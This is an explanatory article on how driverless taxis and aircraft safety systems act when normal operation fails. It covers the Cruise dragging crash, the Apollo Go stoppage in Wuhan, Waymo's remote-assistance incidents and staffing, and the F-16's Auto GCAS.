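A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do when it can't carry on normally. Two companies' cars followed such rules with bad results. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman and stopped. It should have stayed still, but it then pulled over with her trapped underneath. In Wuhan, China, in March 2026, about 100 cars from Apollo Go, the taxi service of the internet company Baidu, halted in traffic and stayed there when they should have continued at least as far as the roadside.

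### Choosing where to stop

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE, the engineering society whose definitions the industry uses, defines this condition only as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the remaining risk need not be minimal, despite the name.

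The car can stop in its lane, pull over, or drive on to somewhere safer. Stopping in the lane takes little more than working brakes, but it leaves the car in other drivers' way. To pull over, the car must also steer, detect what is around it and locate the edge of the road. Driving on takes nearly all of its normal abilities.

Cruise (2024) disclosed many of its own rules when it published an investigation that it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent:

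| What has happened | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Harmless fault | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| Fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
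| Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |
| Collision with a person, classed as frontal | Makes an emergency stop and stays there |
| Collision with a person, classed as a side impact | Moves to the outermost lane and stops |

The more driving ability a car has lost, the sooner it stops and the fewer places it can stop. After a collision, the response also depended on what the car had hit and how severe the impact seemed. The software treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle as a person, which was cautious but didn't help if the software was wrong about where the person was.

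### The crash in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the road ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and then fled.

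This timeline combines Exponent's reconstruction with Koopman's, counting from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
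| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins as her body resists the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a fault response |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so the software would have had no time to recognise her. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras. The software had tracked both her and the Nissan without considering that they might collide. Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. Its conclusion that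 most human drivers would probably have hit her too is more convincing, because they typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would not have driven on after the impact. The Cruise car did because of two errors. The software worked out where an impact had occurred from the positions of the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The woman was lying too close to the car for the relevant laser sensors to detect much of her apart from a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore classed the collision as a side impact, which required a stop in the outermost lane.

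The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the spot as an acceptable place to stop. The car would presumably have stayed still if either the collision had been classified correctly or the map had been right. Instead it paused for a twentieth of a second and moved off, reaching 7.7 mph.

A fault monitor stopped the car. The trapped woman kept the left rear wheel from turning in step with the others, and the software responded as it would to a mechanical problem. Without this response, the car could have kept moving for up to 100 feet while it searched for a place to stop. Exponent describes this final stop as immediate, but Koopman notes that the rules for this kind of fault call for gradual slowing, and three seconds to stop from 7.7 mph or less does look gradual. The software never recognised the person under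 the car, although a side camera showed her lower legs throughout.

### What the remote staff could do

Cruise had a *remote assistance* centre in Arizona, whose staff sent driverless vehicles advice or information without steering or braking them. Nobody there was watching this car continuously, but the car opened a video and audio link within five seconds of the impact. According to Cruise's notes of later interviews, one member of staff saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them to confirm this. Koopman infers that the staff knew about the dragging almost at once. The notes support a weaker conclusion, that the staff saw the car moving and knew it had hit someone.

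A stop button would hardly have helped them. If they connected at five seconds, took 1.5 seconds to react and sent a command over a link with a 0.3-second delay, it would have arrived at 6.8 seconds, a second after the car had begun to stop by itself. If they had connected at three seconds, the command would have arrived about a second before the car began to stop. They could have prevented the dragging only if the car had been designed to wait for them.

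Later that night people had plenty of time to act, and they still used it badly. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. The crews arrived eight minutes after the crash and used its voice link to ask the remote staff to keep the car where it was. Cruise at first logged the crash as minor. In notes for a meeting with regulators the next day, an employee linked the pull-over to the remote staff's description of the crash as a "minor collision". If the employee meant that this description led the car to pull over, that cannot be right, because the car moved off before the remote staff connected.

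The woman was severely injured but survived, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars and accused the company of failing to disclose the pull-over. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intent to mislead. Cruise staff had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it.

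### The recall

Cruise stopped its driverless fleet nationwide on 26 October and recalled its collision-detection software a week later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 installations and describes a defect that could make the car pull over when it should stay still after hitting someone lying low in its path. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, added in its summary that this movement could cause another crash. Cruise updated the software and reported that the new version would have kept the car still on 2 October.

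The company estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 39% if the true rate was one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it was one per 100 million. One crash cannot refute the estimate, but it makes the lower rate look doubtful.

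The recall corrected how the cars responded to one kind of collision, but Koopman wanted them to wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision they detected. He suspects Cruise had chosen to have its cars move quickly after a collision because it had been heavily criticised for cars that stopped and blocked traffic.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

Apollo Go had the same problem on a much larger scale. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stationary taxis at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes some cars standing in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic police officer quoted by GDN Online put the number of stationary taxis at 100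 or more. Police said nobody was hurt, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the backs of the taxis.

Passengers could open the doors. Some stayed inside because they were afraid of the traffic, and the longest wait was about two hours, according to Gioino's *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (2026). The SOS button in each car worked very unevenly. One passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), read on the car's screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed SOS. Someone answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger got out.

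Another passenger pressed the button repeatedly and the system hung up each time. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), reaching customer service by phone took more than 20 calls, and the rescue staff were still slow to come. A reporter quoted by ForkLog (2026) said a third passenger needed half an hour to get through.

Some delay was likely once so many cars had stopped together. In a hypothetical case, ten people spending five minutes on each call would need 50 minutes to answer 100 calls. A help desk staffed for occasional breakdowns would struggle with any similar surge. Sending someone to every car would take longer still.

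### The missing cause

The police's preliminary finding was that a "system failure" had stopped the cars. According to EVMagz, customer service staff told local media that the network was at fault, but Baidu had made no official statement on the cause. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news portal, gives a more detailed account but names no source for it. According to the article, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal risk strategy of stopping on the spot.

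The account is plausible. Around 100 cars are very unlikely to break down separately on the same evening, so they probably had a common cause. But a faulty software update or a mistaken server command could also have stopped them all. Someone answered an SOS call within seconds, which suggests that at least one car could still make a voice call. This is evidence against a complete failure of the mobile network, but not against a failure of Baidu's servers.

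On 2 April, Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation and of the changes it had ordered. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause or what it had fixed. Its report included no mention of published findings from the city.

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. China then stopped issuing new licences nationwide for "level four" vehicles, which drive themselves without human backup within set limits, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that authorisations had resumed by late July. Apollo Go's cars returned to three Wuhan districts in early August, mostly on quieter roads away from the centre. On 18 August the company updated its terms of use,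 which now list network faults and lost communications among the risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. The new terms do not help to move a car that has stopped on an elevated road, though they may help Baidu in a dispute.

### When to move and when to stay

The simplest way to reconcile the two cases is by how well the cars could still detect their surroundings. The Cruise car had just hit something that it could no longer detect properly. In Wuhan, if the cloud account is correct, the cars' sensors, brakes and steering were probably still working. The cars had lost contact with people who might have advised them, but they could perhaps have pulled over without advice.

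More local decision-making would therefore not fix both problems. The Cruise car decided locally and got it wrong within a twentieth of a second. It needed a rule that kept it from moving while the position of someone it might have hit was uncertain. The Wuhan cars apparently needed a rule that let them continue to a safer place after losing the link, as long as nothing else was wrong, and designers can write both rules for the same car.

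Stopping whenever the link fails has some justification, because a car out of contact has lost its human backup, and if its own software fails next, nobody may find out. The rule may also have looked safe for one car at a time, but it is much less safe when a single fault triggers it in 100 cars at once. Other designers have met the same difficulty. Agility's humanoid fell over when it lost its safety controller, and Waymo's taxis stood still in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025.

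Designers can write a rule about moving off after a collision as long as they foresee that a car will sometimes hit a person and lose sight of them, which is an ordinary possibility for any car. Cruise's designers did not need to foresee that a Nissan would throw a woman across from the next lane, even if nobody could have. Staff called the idea of tracking her through such a collision an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman.

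If a rule made the car wait for a person, the car could be hit while stationary. Wuhan allows a very rough estimate of that risk. Suppose, as a guess, that five of the 100 cars were hit from behind and that the cars stood in traffic for an hour on average. That makes one collision for every 1,200 minutes of standing still, or a risk of about 0.08% for a one-minute wait. The risk was probably lower on the San Francisco street, where the speed limit was 25 mph. The chance that a person is underneath a car that has just hit something person-sized and lost track of it must be far higher than one in 1,000. The car should therefore wait, unless being rear-ended is much worse than being dragged.

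The wait would also have given the remote staff a chance to check for the woman before the car moved. They had a video link within seconds, and her legs were in view of a camera. They might still have missed her, particularly if they had only a small picture or were used to approving such requests, so the safest default without an answer would be to stay put. If the link failed after a collision, the car would block the road until someone arrived, which seems acceptable for a rare event.

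Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging and would probably have reduced or prevented mass strandings as well. The first claim needs some caution after Uber's experience with an operator who was not watching the road, but even a distracted operator would probably have felt the impact and kept a foot on the brake if they had time. A stranded car requires much less attention. An operator in Wuhan would have had minutes to notice that the car had stopped and could then have driven it away. Putting someone in every car would remove much of the point of a driverless taxi, so for most companies the practical question is how soon somebody else can reach the car and move it.

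### Rules for lost connections and emergency crews

China's planned mandatory standard on the safety of automated driving systems would require the driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, and not leave the problem to remote staff. Drafters completed the version for approval on 16 June 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. Work on the standard began before the stoppage, as the industry ministry had published a draft for comment in February, but the stoppage is an obvious test case for the requirement.

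The requirement might have changed what happened in Wuhan, depending on how inspectors interpreted "reasonable". If the cars stopped because they had lost their connection to the cloud, they were already following a poor local strategy. An effective test would cut the connection while a car is on an elevated road and check where it stops, then repeat the test with many cars at once. A separate draft traffic law, which FintecDaily reports had its first reading on 25 August, would penalise manufacturers for traffic offences committed while the automated system is driving. If that covers stopping in a fast lane, companies would have a financial reason to find a better fallback.

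California has given more authority to the people who arrive at the scene. Assembly Bill 1777, signed in 2024, placed new duties on driverless car companies from July 2026. They must provide emergency crews with a dedicated telephone line and a two-way voice link in each car. An emergency official can order a company to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area, and the company has two minutes to comply. Police can issue a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

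The voice link is useful but would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because crews there already had one and arrived minutes too late. The power to clear an area could keep more cars from driving into a blocked road. Both work only if the company can contact its cars, which Baidu may have been unable to do. For a car that has lost contact, the crew would need a way to switch off the driving software and move the car themselves, after looking underneath it.

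## Waymo's remote assistance: a machine that asks people for help

The taxis stranded in Wuhan had apparently lost contact with anyone who could advise them. When a car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, sends a question to remote staff, a person usually answers within seconds, and the cars often send questions before anything has gone wrong. People are better suited to answering questions than to watching a car that rarely makes a mistake, because a question gives them something specific to look at. But during a blackout in San Francisco, the cars sent more questions than the staff could answer, and about three weeks later, in January 2026, a wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin.

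### One request for help

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their driverless vehicles from a distance. The published replies include a ten-page letter from Waymo and *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Aurora runs driverless lorries.

According to Waymo's letter, a request starts when the driving software encounters something ambiguous. The car sends a question and views from its sensors to a shared pool of staff, called agents, and the system picks one who is free and certified for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean. For harder ones, the agent might suggest a path round an obstacle. The software compares the advice with what the sensors show at that moment and uses or rejects it. The agent then returns to the pool and may next get a question from a car in another city.

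An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car controls its own driving while it waits. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride across it. Waymo also says the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

Remote assistance differs from continuous monitoring. Nobody at Waymo watches a particular car for mistakes, as the operator in Uber's test car was supposed to do. It also differs from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes. Tesla lets its staff do that as a last resort, starting from a near standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training.

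A remote agent who waits for questions cannot prevent a sudden collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old who had hurried into the road between two stopped cars. The car braked, and the child reported only minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb. Until then the car had stayed stopped in its lane, which is what Koopman wanted Cruise's cars to do after a collision. But Waymo states in its letter that it designs its cars to pull over after a collision with or without a person's confirmation, and does not explain how the software would first check for someone under the car.

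Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Around half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. The half-second round trip to the centres abroad would be a problem for someone steering a car, but it hardly matters when an agent needs several seconds to look at a picture and answer a question.

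The fleet has grown since. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that 2,895 cars made up nearly three quarters of the fleet in November, which implies a total of about 4,000. Waymo does not seem to have published a newer staffing figure. If it still has 70 agents on duty, each now covers about 57 cars.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. According to the video described in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

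The Waymo sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past, and then the agent answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

The Waymo was right to ask for help. It had plenty of time, and waiting for the bus to leave would have had little downside. The agent also had time, but the agent's answer made the outcome worse.

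The companies assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. Waymo's letter says its software refuses path suggestions that are unsafe in current conditions. The Austin incident doesn't quite disprove that, because the agent answered a question of fact rather than suggesting a path. The software could still check that nobody was in the way, and apparently nobody was. It couldn't check the agent's answer as easily, because it had asked for information it lacked. A car can reject advice that contradicts what its sensors clearly show, but it mostly asks for help when they don't show something clearly, so the safeguard is weakest in the cases where the advice matters most.

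A small calculation shows how much doubt should remain after an answer. Suppose the software thinks there is an 80% chance that the bus is loading children, and that agents get such questions wrong 1% of the time. (Both numbers are invented.) After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is

**0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 4%**

That risk is far too high just to save half a minute. If a second agent also answered "No", the chance would fall to about 1 in 2,500, provided the two made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes might not be independent if both were looking at the same poor picture, just as two Patriot batteries with the same software could misread the same signal. A simpler rule would keep the car still while its sensors detected anything resembling an extended stop arm, whatever the agent said.

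Nobody has publicly explained why the agent answered "No". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a comparison of the seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raises the possibility of a slow connection and asks whether the agent had an American driving licence. Neither seems a good explanation, because the agent was in Michigan, where the typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and Waymo requires all its agents to be licensed drivers. A bad view of the bus or haste seems more likely, though that is a guess. Waymo judges its agents on how long they take as well as on correctness, which makes sense for most questions but not for this one.

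### Two investigations still open

The NTSB's account of the Austin incident is still preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, and its recommendations will not be binding.

The road safety regulator NHTSA can require a recall, and since October 2025 it has been investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again while the bus still had its lights on or its stop arm out. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month.

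In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. According to St-Pierre, Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citation since March. Both statements can be true if the later incidents happened mainly over the winter. But the lack of citations is only moderate evidence that the problem is solved, since few school buses run in summer. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while the Atlanta reports depended on someone seeing the car.

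It is unclear how many of these incidents involved a remote agent. The recall was for a software defect, which better agents would not have fixed. Koopman says the Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours and Waymo refused. A pause would have lost Waymo a few hours' business a day, but it would have protected the children whether the software or the agents were at fault.

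Koopman also estimates, very roughly, that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school bus rules, which contradicts the company's own assessment. Human drivers also did poorly on East Oltorf Street, where all five other vehicles that the NTSB counted passed the bus.

### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that they sometimes ask a person for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The blackout also caused a spike in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

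The county transportation authority, SFCTA, summarised the consequences after a public hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. The figure may count some cars more than once, since it is about half of the company's fleet two months later. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. A Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Other Waymos blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and city officials said one response had taken almost an hour.

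Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had few cars, and that they worked well in smaller outages. A rule that was sensible for one car became a hazard when hundreds followed it at once, as apparently happened in Wuhan too.

Before Waymo gave an explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The blackout might have cut the wireless link, or the cars might have been rejecting everything the agents advised. Smith also suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle. Waymo's account of a backlog fits this last explanation best.

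Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answer them matters. If ten cars are stuck in a line and an agent answers the nine at the back, none of them can move. An agent who understood the whole jam would start with the car at the front, but a system that treats each car as a separate case may not show which one that is. Smith also says that a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably isn't "level four".

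Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. The change to the cars is probably the most useful, because it reduces the number of requests for help in the queue. It removes a human check at each junction, but Waymo already had a good deal of evidence from thousands of crossings about how its cars handle them.

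The company's cars caused another jam on 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing, but there were no reports of injuries. It is unclear whether slow remote assistance contributed. San Francisco's mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

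### How a queue gets out of hand

The number of agents a fleet keeps busy is

**cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600**

Waymo does not publish the number of requests or how long its agents spend on each. The example below uses its February figures of 3,000 cars and 70 agents. The request rates and answering times are assumptions and cover only requests that need a person.

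| Requests per car per hour | Time per request | Requests per hour | Agents needed | With 70 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 s | 6,000 | 50 | 20 are free |
| 4 | 30 s | 12,000 | 100 | Backlog grows by 3,600 an hour |
| 4 | 20 s | 12,000 | 67 | They just keep up |

In the first row, fewer than one request in 100 has to wait, if requests arrive independently of one another. A manager might reasonably conclude from this that the company has too many staff.

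In the second row, 70 agents can answer only 8,400 of the 12,000 requests that arrive each hour. After one hour, 3,600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about 26 minutes if agents take them in order. When the rate falls back to two requests per car per hour, the agents can reduce the backlog by only 2,400 requests an hour, so they need another hour and a half to clear it.

A blackout in a single city could double the demand. If 1,000 of the cars are in that city and each asks eight times an hour, while the other 2,000 still ask twice, the total is again 12,000 requests an hour. Because the agents work from a shared pool, a car in Phoenix could wait for help behind cars at dark junctions in San Francisco, unless someone has set priorities.

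The number of agents needed also depends on how many questions the cars normally resolve by themselves. Suppose each car raises six questions an hour and resolves four before anyone answers, leaving the two in the first row. If a blackout stopped the cars from resolving any, the fleet would need 150 agents, even though no car was asking more often than usual.

Growth also uses up the margin. At two requests an hour, a fleet of 4,000 cars needs 67 agents. Claims Journal carries reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. With that many, 70 agents could answer each car only once every two hours and 23 minutes. Waymo says that its cars ask for help less often per mile as the software improves, and that it adjusts staffing accordingly. That should be enough on ordinary days. But staffing for the worst day of the year would leave most agents idle on all the others, so it is probably cheaper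 to ensure that a car can wait somewhere harmless. Interiano says that if nobody answers one of Aurora's lorries, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

### Senator Markey's comparison

Markey's office compared the seven companies' replies and follow-up messages. The table combines its findings with the letters.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where staff work | One-way delay |
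|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms, or 250 ms from abroad |
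| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 ms |

Markey's office particularly criticises Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who hold Philippine driving licences and have a slower connection than staff in the United States. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules that apply where its cars drive, and that only its American staff handle collisions and other complex events. The objection about licences has some force, since rules on school buses differ between countries. The worry about delay seems overdone. The senator's office cites research which found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous, but that research concerns remote driving, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous when staff only give advice. The wrong answer in the Austin case came from an assistant in Michigan, and the backlog in San Francisco added far more to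 the wait than any connection does.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often people intervene. Markey had asked how many sessions occurred per mile or per trip, and in what share of them a person's input changed what the vehicle was going to do. May Mobility answered that companies count sessions differently, so the figures would not be comparable and could mislead. Nuro cited security and confidentiality, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Motional gave no rate, but said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now.

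Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the cars resolve most of them unaided. That is a fair objection to Markey's first figure, but not to his second, which would exclude every request the car resolved by itself. Waymo also calls the figures trade secrets. A competitor might learn something from them, but Waymo could still give them to a regulator in confidence.

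Markey also asked for every incident in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said there were none. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential in a letter dated five weeks after the Austin incident. Two weeks after that, the NTSB published its account of the agent's "No".

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and is working on legislation. He treats frequent requests for help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than their makers claim. They may be, but a low rate would not necessarily be reassuring, because a car that misjudges when it needs help could also ask rarely. A regulator would learn more about safety from how often the remote helpers give wrong answers and how long cars wait in the worst cases.

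### The crash record

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. According to Waymo's comparison with human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, the cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about three, where human drivers would have had 58).

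The comparison has limits. It covers ordinary streets but not motorways. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones. Waymo also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 82%, which is still large. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers, and other researchers can check the results against public data.

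Agents were on duty throughout those miles, so the record shows that bad advice from them is not injuring many people. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes in total. Even if agents had caused all of these, which is hardly possible, the rate would still be less than a fifth of the rate for human drivers.

The record can't show whether agents make the cars safer, because it includes no comparison with cars that had nobody to ask. It also leaves out nearly everything that went wrong in Austin and San Francisco. The crash count doesn't include a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone or one that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes, although a patient could die because of the delay. Koopman adds that a fleet's past mileage may be a poor guide to rare situations. If the trouble with school buses was new in the autumn of 2025, millions of safe miles on older software did not predict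 it.

The good record is a strong reason to keep the cars on the road, but Waymo should still fix these faults. Waymo says it logs every exchange between a car and an agent, so it could publish how many crashes happened during or just after a request, and how often its auditors find that an agent was wrong. This would reveal little about how the software drives.

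## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a machine that overrides the pilot

Waymo's cars drive themselves and request human help in uncertain situations. In some fighter jets, the pilot does the flying and a computer program takes the controls for a few seconds if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fitting this program, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), to its F-16s in 2014, and it has since saved about a dozen pilots. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner also had a program, MCAS, that could move the controls against the pilots' wishes. It played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

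*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes Auto GCAS as a form of *run time assurance*, in which a simple program monitors a more complicated controller and corrects it when necessary. That controller can be a neural network or, as here, the pilot. Nobody can prove in advance that either will always act safely, but engineers can check the monitoring program because it is small and does only one thing.

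### An unconscious student

On 5 May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 above the Arizona desert when a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity drained the blood from the student's brain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 (about 2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds. The cockpit gave a warning to pull up. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" over the radio three times, more urgently each time. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

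In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit), the student remembers waking to the word "recover", seeing the ground and starting to pull up, which the aircraft was already doing.

A blackout like this lasts 12 seconds on average, and the pilot then needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The F-16 had started from about 17,000 feet and was falling fast enough to lose more than 24,000 feet in that time. The instructor noticed the danger early enough but could not control the student's aircraft. A better warning would not have helped, because the only person who could act on it was unconscious.

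### Keeping an escape route open

Auto GCAS stores a digital map of the terrain and tracks the aircraft's position, speed and attitude. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape manoeuvre immediately, and compares that path with the terrain. On the F-16, the manoeuvre is always to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at 5 g. When the predicted path touches a safety buffer above the terrain, the autopilot carries out the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the ground.

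The height needed depends heavily on speed and on the angle of the dive. For an aircraft that is already upright, it is roughly

**h = v² × (1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1) × g)**

where v is the speed, γ the dive angle, n the strength of the pull in g, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull needs about 470 metres. If the aircraft first spends two seconds rolling upright, it loses another 350. At twice the speed, both the pull and the roll need much more room, so a fixed minimum height would be too low for some dives and needlessly high for others. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two rescues in 2020 in which the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground.

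The F-35 has a similar system. The F-22 has a simpler one that uses a fixed floor, which the pilot sets (Popular Science, *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*).

### Preventing collisions comes third

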